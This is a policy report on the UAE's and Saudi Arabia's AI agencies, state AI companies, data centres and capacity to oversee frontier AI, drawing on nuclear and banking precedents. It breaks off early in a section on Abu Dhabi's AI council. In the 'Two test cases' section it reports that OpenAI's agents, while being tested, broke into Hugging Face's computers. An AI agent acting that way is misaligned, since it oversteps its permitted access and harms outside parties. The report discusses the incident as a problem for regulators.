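# AI governance institutions and regulatory capacity in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

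## The agencies, the state companies and what overseeing frontier AI requires

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, neighbouring Gulf monarchies, have both made artificial intelligence a national project. State-owned and state-backed companies in both countries build data centres, rent out computing power, train their own language models and invest in American AI firms. Much of the computing power they plan is meant for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time and the work of training and running them.

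A government that hosts such sites may one day have to decide what happens inside them. Oversight here means a public body's ability to learn of AI work, test it, order changes to it and stop it. People who follow the Gulf disagree about whether the UAE and Saudi Arabia could do this. Some think Gulf rulers can build a strict regulator whenever they want one. Others think no state can police companies its own rulers own. Still others focus instead on the United States, which controls the supply of advanced chips. All of them are arguing about the same agencies, companies and laws, and the laws are made in ways that may be unfamiliar to readers from parliamentary countries.

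### How the two states make law

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates (Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain, Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah), each with a hereditary ruler. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council and elect one of themselves president. The president is by custom the ruler of Abu Dhabi, and the prime minister is the ruler of Dubai. The constitution gives the federation authority over certain subjects, including defence, foreign affairs, communications and the main civil and criminal codes, and leaves the rest to the emirates.

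A federal bill starts in the Cabinet and goes to the Federal National Council, an advisory assembly, for comment before the president and the Supreme Council approve it. The president can also issue a decree-law with the Cabinet's agreement, which is a shorter process. UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Regarding the Capital Market Authority* (2025) is a typical example, opening in the president's own voice and listing the earlier statutes he has reviewed. Decree-laws also create new agencies. In October 2025, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE President issues a Federal Decree Law* (2025), the president issued a decree-law creating an authority for ambulances and civil defence, and a separate decree naming the serving health minister as its chairman. The decree-law gave the authority "financial and administrative independence" and had it report to the Cabinet. Such independence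 means that an agency has its own budget and staff, but a minister can still run it.

A statute may also go unapplied until the Cabinet issues its implementing regulations. The UAE's federal data protection law (PDPL) dates from 2021, but its implementing regulations had still not been issued in June 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026).

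Each emirate also makes its own laws. Abu Dhabi set up the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC) through its Law No. 3 of 2024 (Latham & Watkins, *AI in the UAE*, 2025). The UAE also has free zones, which are districts with special rules for foreign investors. Most offer licences and tax relief, but the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) also have their own commercial law, common-law courts and regulators. A 2004 federal law exempts financial free zones from federal civil and commercial law but not from federal criminal law.

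Much depends on whether a building is in a free zone, and even specialists disagree about which rules apply there. In *The new playbook for AI leadership*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Ray, Pan and Brens (2026) write that Dubai's rules on autonomous vehicles do not apply in the free zones. The law firm Latham & Watkins, citing the statute by number, says that they do. The law firm's account is more specific and probably right.

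Unlike the UAE, Saudi Arabia has no emirates that share power with the central government. Its Basic Law of Governance, which King Fahd issued in 1992, makes the king the final authority over every branch of government. The king can act alone by royal order, as King Salman did when he founded the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) in 2019. For an ordinary statute, a ministry writes a draft, the Shura Council (150 members, all appointed by the king) gives an opinion, the Council of Ministers approves the draft by resolution, and the king ratifies it by royal decree. Ministries and agencies then write the detailed regulations.

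The Council of Ministers, or Cabinet, also passes standalone resolutions. These can assign an agency new duties, but they can also do very little. In March 2026, for example, the Cabinet declared 2026 the Year of AI, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has presided over the Cabinet as prime minister since 2022.

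Neither country has an elected legislature that could block a law on AI, so the rulers of either could enact a statute on frontier training runs within weeks. Writing the regulations and hiring people to enforce them would take longer. The UAE would also have to settle whether the federal government, an individual emirate or a free zone was in charge.

### The agencies and the companies

In 2017 the UAE became the first country to appoint a minister for AI, and it has rearranged its AI bodies several times since. The latest change came on 14 June 2026, when Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced an AI and Data Authority under the same minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama. The authority takes over the minister's AI office, the digital-government arm of the telecoms regulator and the UAE Data Office, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin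 Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*. Its legal powers depend on the text of its founding law, not on the announcement. Two months earlier, the government had renamed its Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government*.

Sources describe the role of Abu Dhabi's AIATC differently. According to Latham & Watkins, it regulates and oversees AI projects, research, infrastructure and investment in the emirate. Ray and colleagues describe a council of government and industry leaders that aims to make Abu Dhabi a global hub for technology investment, and according to the UAE Government's official portal, it supports the emirate's efforts to attract investment, partnerships and talent. One body may well do both jobs, but a regulator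 that also has to attract investors has a reason to be lenient with them.

| Body | Founded | Chair or head | What it does | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UAE, federal** | | | | |
| AI and Data Authority | Announced June 2026 | Omar Sultan Al Olama | National AI strategy, government data, digital services, standards for federal bodies | Federal Cabinet |
| **UAE, Abu Dhabi and Dubai** | | | | |
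| AIATC | January 2024 | Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan (named 2024) | AI policy for Abu Dhabi | Government of Abu Dhabi |
| Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC) | 2020 | Faisal Al Bannai, secretary general (in post 2025) | Directs and funds applied research | Government of Abu Dhabi |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | 2020 | Under ATRC's leadership | Research arm of ATRC; makes the Falcon language models | ATRC |
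| G42 | 2018 | Sheikh Tahnoun | AI group; leads the UAE-US AI Campus | Its owners, with Sheikh Tahnoun in control |
| Core42 | 2023 | Under G42's leadership | G42's cloud and infrastructure company | G42 |
| MGX | March 2024 | Sheikh Tahnoun (named 2024) | Invests in AI companies and infrastructure | Its founders, G42 and the state fund Mubadala |
| DIFC | 2004 | Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, president (in post 2025) | Financial free zone with its own courts and regulators | Government of Dubai |
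| ADGM | 2013 | Ahmed Jasim Al Zaabi (in post 2025) | Financial free zone with its own courts and regulators | Government of Abu Dhabi |
| **Saudi Arabia** | | | | |
| SDAIA | August 2019 | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | National data and AI policy | Prime minister |
| HUMAIN | May 2025 | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | Builds data centres, rents out computing power, develops models | Public Investment Fund (PIF) |
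| Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) | 2001, as the telecoms regulator | Minister of communications | Regulates telecoms, cloud services and space | Its board, under the minister |
| National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) | 2017 | Musaed Al-Aiban (named 2017) | Sets and enforces cybersecurity rules | The king |
| **United States** | | | | |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | 2002, under this name | An under secretary of commerce | Controls exports of advanced AI chips | Secretary of commerce |

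Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president, heads both the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy and the largest companies subject to it. The Saudi crown prince chairs the country's AI authority, the AI company HUMAIN and the Public Investment Fund (PIF), which owns HUMAIN. The state holds HUMAIN either way, but how much of it PIF still owns is a little uncertain. The business press calls the company PIF-owned, while Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a weaker source, puts the stake of the state oil company Aramco at 49%.

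### The data centres

Companies and journalists measure AI data centres by the electric power they draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). The largest plan by power in either country is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, a site of about 26 square kilometres with room for 5 GW. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank at a cost of $30 billion. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), a commentary in The National by the adviser Andrea Zanon, points out that press reports often confuse the campus with its first phase. Everything beyond the first gigawatt is still only planned.

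The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, of which its data centres used about 3, according to Zanon. One gigawatt running around the clock for a year would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours, three times as much as all the country's data centres. The full campus would raise national electricity demand by a quarter.

Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that marked Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. In September six people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that officials were revising the plan for the site (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The first phase would go ahead with added protection, while the remaining 4 GW would probably be spread across a network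 of smaller sites around the country, some of them underground. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final design.

G42 and its partners planned to switch on the first 200 MW during 2026, but it is hard to tell whether they have. On 27 October, Zanon still listed it as due and called progress unclear. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported the same month that the 200 MW was almost finished, and quoted an executive of a state AI company who insisted that work had never stopped.

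The telecoms company du already operates two much smaller clusters in Dubai, one of 5.1 MW with around 4,000 Nvidia chips and a newer one of more than 13 MW, according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026). Du also plans an AI park of up to 1 GW.

HUMAIN's building programme is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the company broke ground with DataVolt, a Saudi data centre developer, at Oxagon, the industrial district of the Neom development on the Red Sea. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) puts the campus's planned size at 1.5 GW, with 100 MW under construction. Six weeks later Nebius, a Dutch firm that rents out AI computing power, became HUMAIN's first customer, signing a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW, with capacity arriving in stages from the last quarter of 2027.

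HUMAIN has also agreed with Nvidia on chips for up to 84 MW, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Installation of the first 14 MW, about 6,000 chips for HUMAIN's own cloud service, was due to start in the last quarter of 2026. Another 70 MW should follow from mid-2027, including 50 MW for an American client that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name.

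The company is targeting 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. The 84 MW in the Nvidia plan is about 5% of the 2027 target. Nexithon Technologies reports that on 8 November a state infrastructure fund signed loans to HUMAIN of up to $293 million for chips covering about 25 MW, and up to $373 million for grid connections that could one day serve 1 GW. Saudi Arabia is preparing for very large sites, but the announced gigawatts should not be mistaken for working data centres.

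### Training a model and running one

Such a building can be used to train AI models or to run them. In training, tens of thousands of chips work on a single job for weeks or months, constantly passing results to one another. They produce the model's weights, a file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished weights to answer questions or to drive agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Inference splits easily into small independent jobs, so it can take place in many scattered buildings at once.

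Nearly all the AI work that companies and officials have so far described in the Gulf involves running models rather than training them. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, said the finished Stargate UAE could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times. In November 2026 OpenAI signed a group of agreements in Abu Dhabi. They cover government services and education (The National, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, 2026) and the planning of oil production at the state company ADNOC (UA.News, *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026), Rod Solaimani, an OpenAI policy official, listed the areas of cooperation as energy, government, investment and the deployment of AI. He did not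 list training a frontier model in the UAE. The agreements also leave open where the models serving these customers will run, which could be Abu Dhabi or Texas.

No developer has publicly announced a frontier training run in either country. TII trains its Falcon models, but they are smaller than the frontier systems of their time. The lack of announcements is weak evidence that no frontier training has happened there, because developers rarely announce where they train, and companies like Nebius rent chips to customers who decide how to use them.

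The first phase of Stargate UAE, once finished, would be large enough to train a model that most regulators would want to know about. HUMAIN's first order works out at about 430 chips per megawatt, so 200 MW of similar equipment would hold roughly 86,000 chips. A chip of that generation can do around 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, and a large run uses perhaps a third of that capacity. At that rate, the 86,000 chips would do about 6 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in around three weeks. California's 2025 law treats models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as frontier models. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵, which HUMAIN's 6,000 chips could cross in about a month. These figures are rough, and the newest models have probably used several times 10²⁶ operations.

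Splitting up the rest of the Abu Dhabi campus could have the opposite effect. Large training runs work best when the chips sit close together, so a network of smaller protected sites suits inference better. This affects only the later phases, since the first gigawatt stays in one place.

### Five requirements of oversight

For a public body to oversee work of this kind, it needs five things.

A government overseeing frontier AI has to know about development early enough to act. It can require developers to report large training runs, as the EU does, or require data-centre operators to report what their big customers are doing. The Gulf states also have a source of information that most countries lack. In the UAE, state-backed entities plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand for electricity together, and in Saudi Arabia a state fund lends the money for the chips. Officials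 can therefore know how much hardware a site holds and how much power it draws without asking a regulator. They cannot tell from this whose model is on the machines or what it can do.

Access is the next requirement, and developers are less willing to grant it. Testers need to use the model themselves, preferably without the filters that the developer adds for the public. They also need the developer's own test results and, for agents, logs of what the agents did. A developer can grant all this voluntarily, but it can also withdraw it. Owning the data centre that a developer uses does not in itself give the owner a right to this access.

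The overseer also needs the legal power to order a developer to make changes or stop work, with a penalty for refusal. The UAE's 2024 AI charter sets out twelve principles on matters such as safety and human oversight, but it is soft law and carries no penalty. Ray and colleagues write that the charter and the country's other ethical guidelines "lack enforcement mechanisms, limiting their practical reach."

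Ownership offers another way to shut down a site. A ruler who controls the company that runs it can have it switched off with a telephone call, faster than any regulator in London or Brussels could act. But no reasons are published, there is nothing to appeal, and this works only while the ruler wants the site off. It also does nothing about weights the developer has already copied to another country. Ownership therefore partly meets this requirement, but it counts against the state on independence.

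The government also needs people who can design a test for a dangerous capability, interpret the results and notice when a developer's engineers are steering the conversation. The team need not be large, but researchers at a state laboratory or state company count toward it only if the regulator can call on them and they are not judging their own employer's product. A decree can create a legal power quickly, but training or recruiting such a team takes years under any form of government.

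Finally, independence is the freedom to rule against the companies under oversight, and against their owners, without being overruled or dismissed for it. Some signs of it can be looked up, such as whether the head of the agency serves a fixed term, who can remove that person and on what grounds, whether the agency publishes its decisions, and whether a court can review them. The best sign is a decision that imposed a loss on a powerful company and was not overturned. A separate budget and administration, the formula in the Emirati decree-law on civil defence, is not enough to establish this freedom, and neither is a regulator's willingness to fine small foreign firms.

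A body that has four of the five can still fail because it lacks the fifth. An agency with wide powers but no engineers would have to rely on the developer's claims about what a model can do, and skilled testers without legal backing could only publish their concerns, if the government allowed even that. Rulers can also supply some of the five more easily than others. They can issue laws and provide budgets at will, but independence limits their own power. Much of the disagreement about the two countries is over whether an absolute monarch can grant independence and then respect it, and whether good oversight is possible without it.

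### Two test cases

Abstract requirements are easy to tick off, so it helps to have particular events in mind.

In case A, a developer starts a frontier training run in a local data centre. Suppose this happens at Oxagon in 2028. HUMAIN develops the campus, DataVolt owns and operates the site, and Nebius rents part of it and sells computing time to customers around the world, one of which begins to train a very large model. Two or three contracts separate that developer from the Saudi state, which is involved through its fund. Would any Saudi agency hear of the run before it finished? If one did, could it require tests or better protection for the model's weights, and who would receive the order? The same questions arise in Abu Dhabi, where the chain of contracts is shorter and the companies are better known.

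The case gets harder if the developer is local. If HUMAIN trained the model itself, the state would easily learn about it, but it would be hard to find an official willing to tell a company chaired by the crown prince to wait. A training run takes weeks or months, so case A leaves time for deliberation. The best time for the overseer to act is before the run starts, when a delay disrupts the developer least.

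Case B, in which AI agents running in the same data centre break into outside computers, leaves much less time. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. OpenAI was testing those agents and had not sold them to anyone, so an incident like this requires only agents running in a data centre, not a training run or a careless customer. Both governments are openly encouraging that use of data centres.

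The victims in case B may well be in another country, and their complaint may be the first sign of trouble. Someone then has to trace the attack to a building in Abu Dhabi or Neom, find out which tenant's agents are responsible, cut them off without taking down hospitals or ministries that share the site, and secure the logs before anyone deletes them. All of this might have to happen within a day or two. A cybersecurity authority would suit the job better than an AI ministry, and it would need engineers on call at night. The data centre's owner would have strong reasons to keep the matter quiet. If the owner is the state, the government would share those reasons, and the foreign victim would have to ask for help from people whom publicity would embarrass.

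## The view that Gulf rulers can build a strict regulator when they want one

A government that expected either of these events could prepare for it, and some people think the Gulf monarchies could do so faster than almost any elected government. They argue that the UAE and Saudi Arabia lack a strict AI regulator because their leaders have not yet asked for one. If the Emirati president or the Saudi crown prince did, they say, he could issue the law within weeks, pay foreign experts enough to attract them and stop older ministries from interfering.

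### The case for speed

Emirati officials tend to praise fast policymaking and only imply a comparison with parliaments. A speaker on Emirati policy quoted by Retail Banker International said that nobody has all the answers about AI yet, so a government has to be "agile and quite quick in changing your policies and regulations." Omar Sultan Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, says officials should understand the technology before they write rules for it. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2024, he complained that some were "approaching this with ignorance", according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister Omar Sultan al Olama*.

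Supporters of this view could add that the first version of any rule on frontier AI will probably be wrong somewhere, because models change faster than legislatures can act. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. A ruler who can amend a decree in a month can try a strict rule, see how it affects developers and correct it.

The UAE has some record of changing its laws quickly. Speakers at a Davos panel in January 2026 credited it with updating 90% of its laws in four years, according to Digital Watch's *Regulating at the Speed of Code*. Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary general of the Cabinet, told the same panel that the government was building an AI model to help draft legislation and collect comments on it (Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate*). If this plan succeeds, businesses can expect their obligations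 to change more often, a Dubai lawyer says in Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*. Developers who plan training runs a year ahead may not welcome that. Rulers who can tighten rules quickly could also loosen them just as fast.

Fast drafting does not guarantee enforcement either. The UAE had not issued implementing regulations for its data protection law, had not clearly named anyone to supervise private companies under it, and had never made the data office it announced fully operational, as Morgan Lewis noted. Ray and colleagues count the country's agility as a real advantage, but they write that it leaves less room for public deliberation and independent oversight, which is partly why they give the UAE a middling score for governance.

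### Well-run companies in slow states

Better evidence for the optimists is that several Gulf monarchies have built profitable, well-managed state companies. Political scientists had long expected oil monarchies to run almost everything badly, because a ruler with oil income can hand out jobs and contracts as favours. In *Defying the resource curse* (2010), Steffen Hertog, who studies Gulf politics, gave two reasons for the companies' success. The monarchies had no "populist-mobilizational" history, meaning that no revolutionary government had used state firms to reward and rally the masses. Their rulers also had real autonomy in economic policy, so they could protect a chosen company from anyone seeking favours from it.

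Egypt, Iraq and Iran nationalised their oil in the 1950s and 1960s, and new military leaders in Egypt and Iraq did so abruptly. The Gulf monarchs waited until the 1970s and 1980s and negotiated smooth takeovers from the foreign owners, according to Good Authority's *Can there be good Middle Eastern state-owned enterprises*.

Hertog treats efficient Gulf institutions as exceptions. In a later chapter, *GCC Energy Sectors as ‘Islands of Efficiency’* (2012), he concedes that important parts of the Gulf states are "inefficient, opaque and slow", with overstaffed ministries and pay unrelated to productivity. This helps the optimists' case, because an AI regulator would only have to be one more exception.

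But the institutions Hertog studied are companies. A well-run oil company earns money for its ruler, who can judge its performance from the accounts. A good regulator sometimes stops projects he is paying for, and he can't see the accidents it prevents. A ruler with enough autonomy to shield a company's managers from meddling ministers can also overrule an inspector. Hertog's work makes it plausible that the UAE or Saudi Arabia could staff a competent AI agency, but it doesn't settle whether that agency could refuse something the ruler wanted. The best evidence on that question comes from a nuclear power station.

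### The nuclear regulator

In April 2008 the UAE published a nuclear energy policy in which it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, both of which can also produce material for bombs. A federal decree-law of September 2009 created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR). Three months later Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed, president of the UAE and ruler of Abu Dhabi, set up the state company that would own the reactors, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC). ENEC then chose a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four reactors at Barakah, on the Abu Dhabi coast.

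FANR had strong powers on paper. Nobody could carry out nuclear work without its licence, and its inspectors could enter a site at any time. The operator had to hand over any information FANR thought necessary, including its suppliers' trade secrets. FANR's board members, all Emirati nationals, could not take part in the work they regulated. The chairman sent an annual report to the minister of presidential affairs, who was not in charge of energy.

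The board looked abroad for expertise and chose William Travers, a former executive director for operations at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as FANR's first director general. By September 2011 the authority had 128 staff and many vacancies, according to *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011), a report by thirteen experts whom the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent at the government's request. Foreigners held many of the senior technical posts. Outside contractors did half the work of reviewing the application to build the plant, about 18 person-years, while FANR's staff assessed their work and wrote the final evaluations.

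The team judged FANR's "effective independence" to be "high and satisfactory", but it based this mostly on interviews with people at FANR and ENEC, and it admitted that nobody yet knew what would happen if the regulator delayed the plant. It also found no way to appeal a FANR decision in court. An unhappy applicant could only ask the same board to reconsider.

ENEC had planned for the plant to generate power from 2017, but in May of that year it postponed the first reactor to 2018 because its operating company, Nawah, was not ready for a licence. The energy minister said in September that the reactor would definitely be running in 2018. In January 2018 FANR's director general, Christer Viktorsson, told reporters that he could not yet license Nawah or say when he would, according to Arab News' *UAE nuclear plant operator not ready to get license yet* (2018). He said the reactor was almost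 ready but Nawah was not.

Builders finished the first reactor at the $25 billion site that March. A year later, Viktorsson was still saying that FANR was "not yet ready to issue the operating licence" (World Nuclear News' *FANR in final stages of Barakah licensing process*). The reactor stood idle for almost two years until FANR issued the licence in February 2020, after reviewing a 14,000-page application, making more than 185 inspections and sending around 2,000 requests for further information (World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*).

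This is the strongest evidence for the optimists' view. A regulator that answered to the same ruler as the company contradicted a minister's public promise and kept its position until the operator met its requirements. ENEC had itself announced the first delay and blamed its own operator, which weakens the evidence somewhat. Nobody has shown that the company or the government pressed FANR for an early licence and lost. Still, a weaker regulator could have let the operator finish its training on the job.

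The UAE has taken much longer to set up fines than other parts of the system. A follow-up IAEA mission in 2015 found that the UAE had dealt with 43 of the 48 findings from 2011, and it asked the government to finish setting up a system of fines (IAEA (2015)). In June 2026 FANR was still developing its regulation on fines and other enforcement measures, according to Gulf Today's *IAEA chief praises UAE nuclear safety and incident resilience* (2026). FANR could always suspend or revoke a licence, but that is a drastic remedy for a small breach.

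### What Washington asked for and what it let pass

The UAE wanted American cooperation for its reactors, which under American law required an agreement that Congress could block. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice signed a first version in January 2009. The incoming Obama administration reopened it and added an explicit ban on enrichment and reprocessing facilities in the UAE. Stein (2009) writes in *U.S. – UAE Nuclear Cooperation* that the earlier version already allowed Washington to end the deal and demand its material and equipment back if the UAE acquired such facilities. The UAE also accepted an additional protocol with the IAEA, which allows inspections at short notice and samples from places the government has not declared. The decree-law creating FANR came out on 23 September 2009, while Congress was still reviewing the agreement, to which it had until 17 October to object.

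The UAE's record on export controls in the same years was different. After 2004, when investigators learned that the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had used Dubai as a hub for smuggling nuclear equipment, American officials pressed the UAE to stop banned goods passing through its ports. The UAE adopted a stronger export-control law in 2007. As of mid-2010, it had neither issued regulations to implement the law nor fully staffed the body meant to enforce it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*.

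The UAE was dealing with the United States in both cases, yet it built a serious nuclear regulator and left its export-control agency half empty. Trade with Iran probably explains much of the difference. Iran was the largest market for the UAE's non-oil exports, Dubai's free zones earned money from the traffic, and strict enforcement would have annoyed a large neighbour. The United States also did not make the reactor deal depend on export controls. A bill in Congress would have done so, but it had only nine co-sponsors in July 2009, and the nuclear agreement came into force without it. American pressure worked where the UAE's rulers wanted the result and the United States was withholding something they needed. They were much less keen on export controls, and they got their reactors without strict enforcement.

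### Money laundering and the grey list

Something similar happened in banking a decade later. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and sends assessors to check how governments apply them. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" for increased monitoring, which makes foreign banks warier of doing business there.

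The UAE passed a law against money laundering in 2002 and replaced it in 2018, but FATF's assessment of April 2020 found too few prosecutions, especially in Dubai. In response, the central bank opened a department for supervising banks' controls in 2020, and in 2021 the Cabinet created an Executive Office to coordinate the work and Dubai set up a specialised court. FATF still put the UAE on the grey list in March 2022. It asked for more investigations and prosecutions, more staff for the unit that analyses suspicious transactions, and closer supervision of businesses such as property agents and gold dealers. Fines rose sharply, and FATF took the country off the list in February 2024, after a visit by its assessors.

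Two months after the UAE left the grey list, the European Parliament blocked its removal from the EU's own list of high-risk countries, where it stayed until 2025. The number of prosecutions and fines is also a poor test of independence, since a government can raise it a great deal without touching anyone close to a ruling family. The grey-listing does show that the UAE can enforce a neglected law within about four years once neglect becomes expensive.

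### Dubai in 2004

The third precedent counts somewhat against this view. When Dubai planned its financial free zone, the DIFC, it wanted a regulator that international banks would trust. It hired Ian Hay Davison, a former chief executive of the Lloyd's of London insurance market, as chairman, and Phillip Thorpe, a former managing director at Britain's Financial Services Authority, as chief executive. In June 2004, before the centre had opened, Dubai dismissed both men after a dispute over the regulator's independence.

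The dismissals embarrassed Dubai in front of the banks it was courting. The DIFC opened that September under a new law that made its regulator, the Dubai Financial Services Authority, a separate body. Dubai soon hired another foreigner, David Knott, who had led Australia's corporate regulator. In 2019 the authority fined two companies in the Abraaj private-equity group about $315 million, although Abraaj was a privately owned firm that had already collapsed. Since then the authority has kept a good reputation among foreign firms, and the DIFC now has its own technology rules.

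Optimists can fairly read the episode as a ruler correcting a mistake because he needed the banks. But the banks reacted only after the two men had lost their jobs, so the reaction protected their successors instead. With a frontier training run or an attack by AI agents, the harm may already have happened by the time a ruler learns that dismissing the regulator was a mistake.

### Can an absolute monarch bind himself?

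All these cases share an old problem that economists call credible commitment. A king who can do anything cannot easily make a promise that people will rely on, because nothing stops him from breaking it. Lenders therefore charge him more, and investors stay away. He would be better off if he could limit his own power, but he can repeal any law he issues to do so.

A ruler can make a promise more credible by letting a treaty partner or foreign inspector monitor him and by putting something he values at risk if he breaks it. The UAE did this with its reactors. It could expel the IAEA's inspectors, but that would endanger its supply of foreign fuel and the cooperation of the governments that helped it build the plant. The decree-law alone would not have convinced Washington that FANR was independent.

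Even this binding commitment is conditional. Under a minute to the American agreement, its terms must be "no less favorable" than those the United States gives other countries in the region. Stein notes that the UAE can ask to renegotiate if a neighbour gets a better deal. If Washington allowed Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium, the UAE would have grounds to reopen its own promise not to do so.

Saudi Arabia is mainly an untested case. Its Cabinet set up a separate Nuclear and Radiological Regulatory Commission in 2018, nine years after the UAE created FANR. The country has no nuclear power station to license, so the commission has never had to delay a state company's finished reactor. The Saudi government was also slower to accept outside limits. Until the end of 2024, it kept an exemption from routine IAEA inspections meant for countries with very little nuclear material. Crown Prince Mohammed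 bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran obtained a nuclear weapon, the kingdom would work to do the same (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The Saudi state may well be able to copy FANR, but its rulers have not yet shown that they would accept the constraints that came with it. Anti-money-laundering regulation is a somewhat better precedent, since Saudi Arabia went through a FATF assessment and became a full member in 2019.

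### Does frontier AI have what the successes had?

No international agency has the right to enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Neom and examine the AI work there. According to IT-Online, Al Olama has said that the ideal technology rules would be government-led, driven by the private sector and endorsed by multilateral bodies. He also called artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most mental work, "not a singular country's problem." But endorsement is much weaker than the oversight of the IAEA and FATF, which sent people to check.

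The United States controls the most advanced chips, which the Gulf needs, and can attach conditions to them. American officials could use that power to ask for a safety regulator, as they used the reactor agreement to get a ban on enrichment, but whether they would depends on what they want from the Gulf. The export-control precedent is discouraging, since Washington raised the matter for years and then let the main deal go ahead without it.

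It is harder to judge whether the rulers want a strict AI regulator. They had an obvious reason to be careful with reactors, because an accident at Barakah would contaminate Emirati land and the sea from which the country gets its drinking water. The victims of a badly supervised AI system may be anywhere. In case B, where AI agents attack outside computers, a state-backed data centre and its tenants would bear the cost of preventing damage to a foreign company.

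Al Olama's historical examples also suggest that he worries about governments being too strict. In a speech reported by Khaleej Times, he called himself "pro-regulation in ways that are necessary" but warned against over-regulating AI and recalled how Britain had hampered its early motor industry in the 1800s. He also cited the printing press to Oxford Business Group, saying the Arab world had banned it for 200 years. An accident could change the mood quickly, and the speed of decree-making would then be an asset. Until one happens, the Emirati government has more obvious reasons to attract AI work than to slow it down.

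There is also a technical objection to the nuclear comparison. FANR could draw on existing standards for reactor safety, but a new AI regulator would find no comparable body of rules to copy. FANR's founding law required it to take account of the IAEA's standards, which had grown out of decades of experience. FANR also borrowed heavily from American rules, and choosing a Korean reactor design helped because Korean regulations resemble American ones. The IAEA's team wrote that this had "greatly facilitated" FANR's work. In AI, experts still disagree about which tests show that a model is dangerous and how much passing a test proves.

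Optimists can answer that Brussels and Washington lack settled standards too, and that a government that revises its rules easily should suffer less from the lack. I think they are right about drafting, but FANR's reputation came from its slowness. It issued its first licence, for choosing a site, within about five months of its creation, but took roughly five years to decide on the licence to operate the first reactor. A new regulator of frontier AI will not have a decade to hire and train people before its first big decision. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE was due in the same year that the country's AI and Data Authority was announced.

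Standards also helped outsiders judge the regulator. The IAEA could make 48 findings about the UAE because it had standards to compare the country with, and its second team could count how many the government had dealt with. Without such standards, outsiders may be unable to tell a lax decision about an AI model from a reasonable one, so a ruler risks less by overriding his regulator.

But some duties don't require scientific agreement. A government can require developers to report every training run above a set number of operations, keep their AI agents' logs for a year, and tell a named official about a break-in within a day. Either country could issue such rules by decree next month, and a customer or foreign victim with the right records could show that a company had broken them.

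## The view that a state cannot police companies its rulers own

Even rules this simple need someone to enforce them. Critics of the Gulf states say no official there could enforce them against the companies that matter, because the rulers and their closest relatives own or chair those companies. This argument depends less on the wording of laws than on who holds which post, so testing it means examining the posts.

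### Abu Dhabi's AI council

Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, president of the UAE and ruler of Abu Dhabi, founded AIATC by a law of 22 January 2024. The council develops and implements policy on research, infrastructure and investment in AI and other advanced technology, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues law establishing Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*. Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Adopted Law Establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, adds that it plans financing and research with local and foreign partners, chooses investment priorities, and starts its own investment projects.

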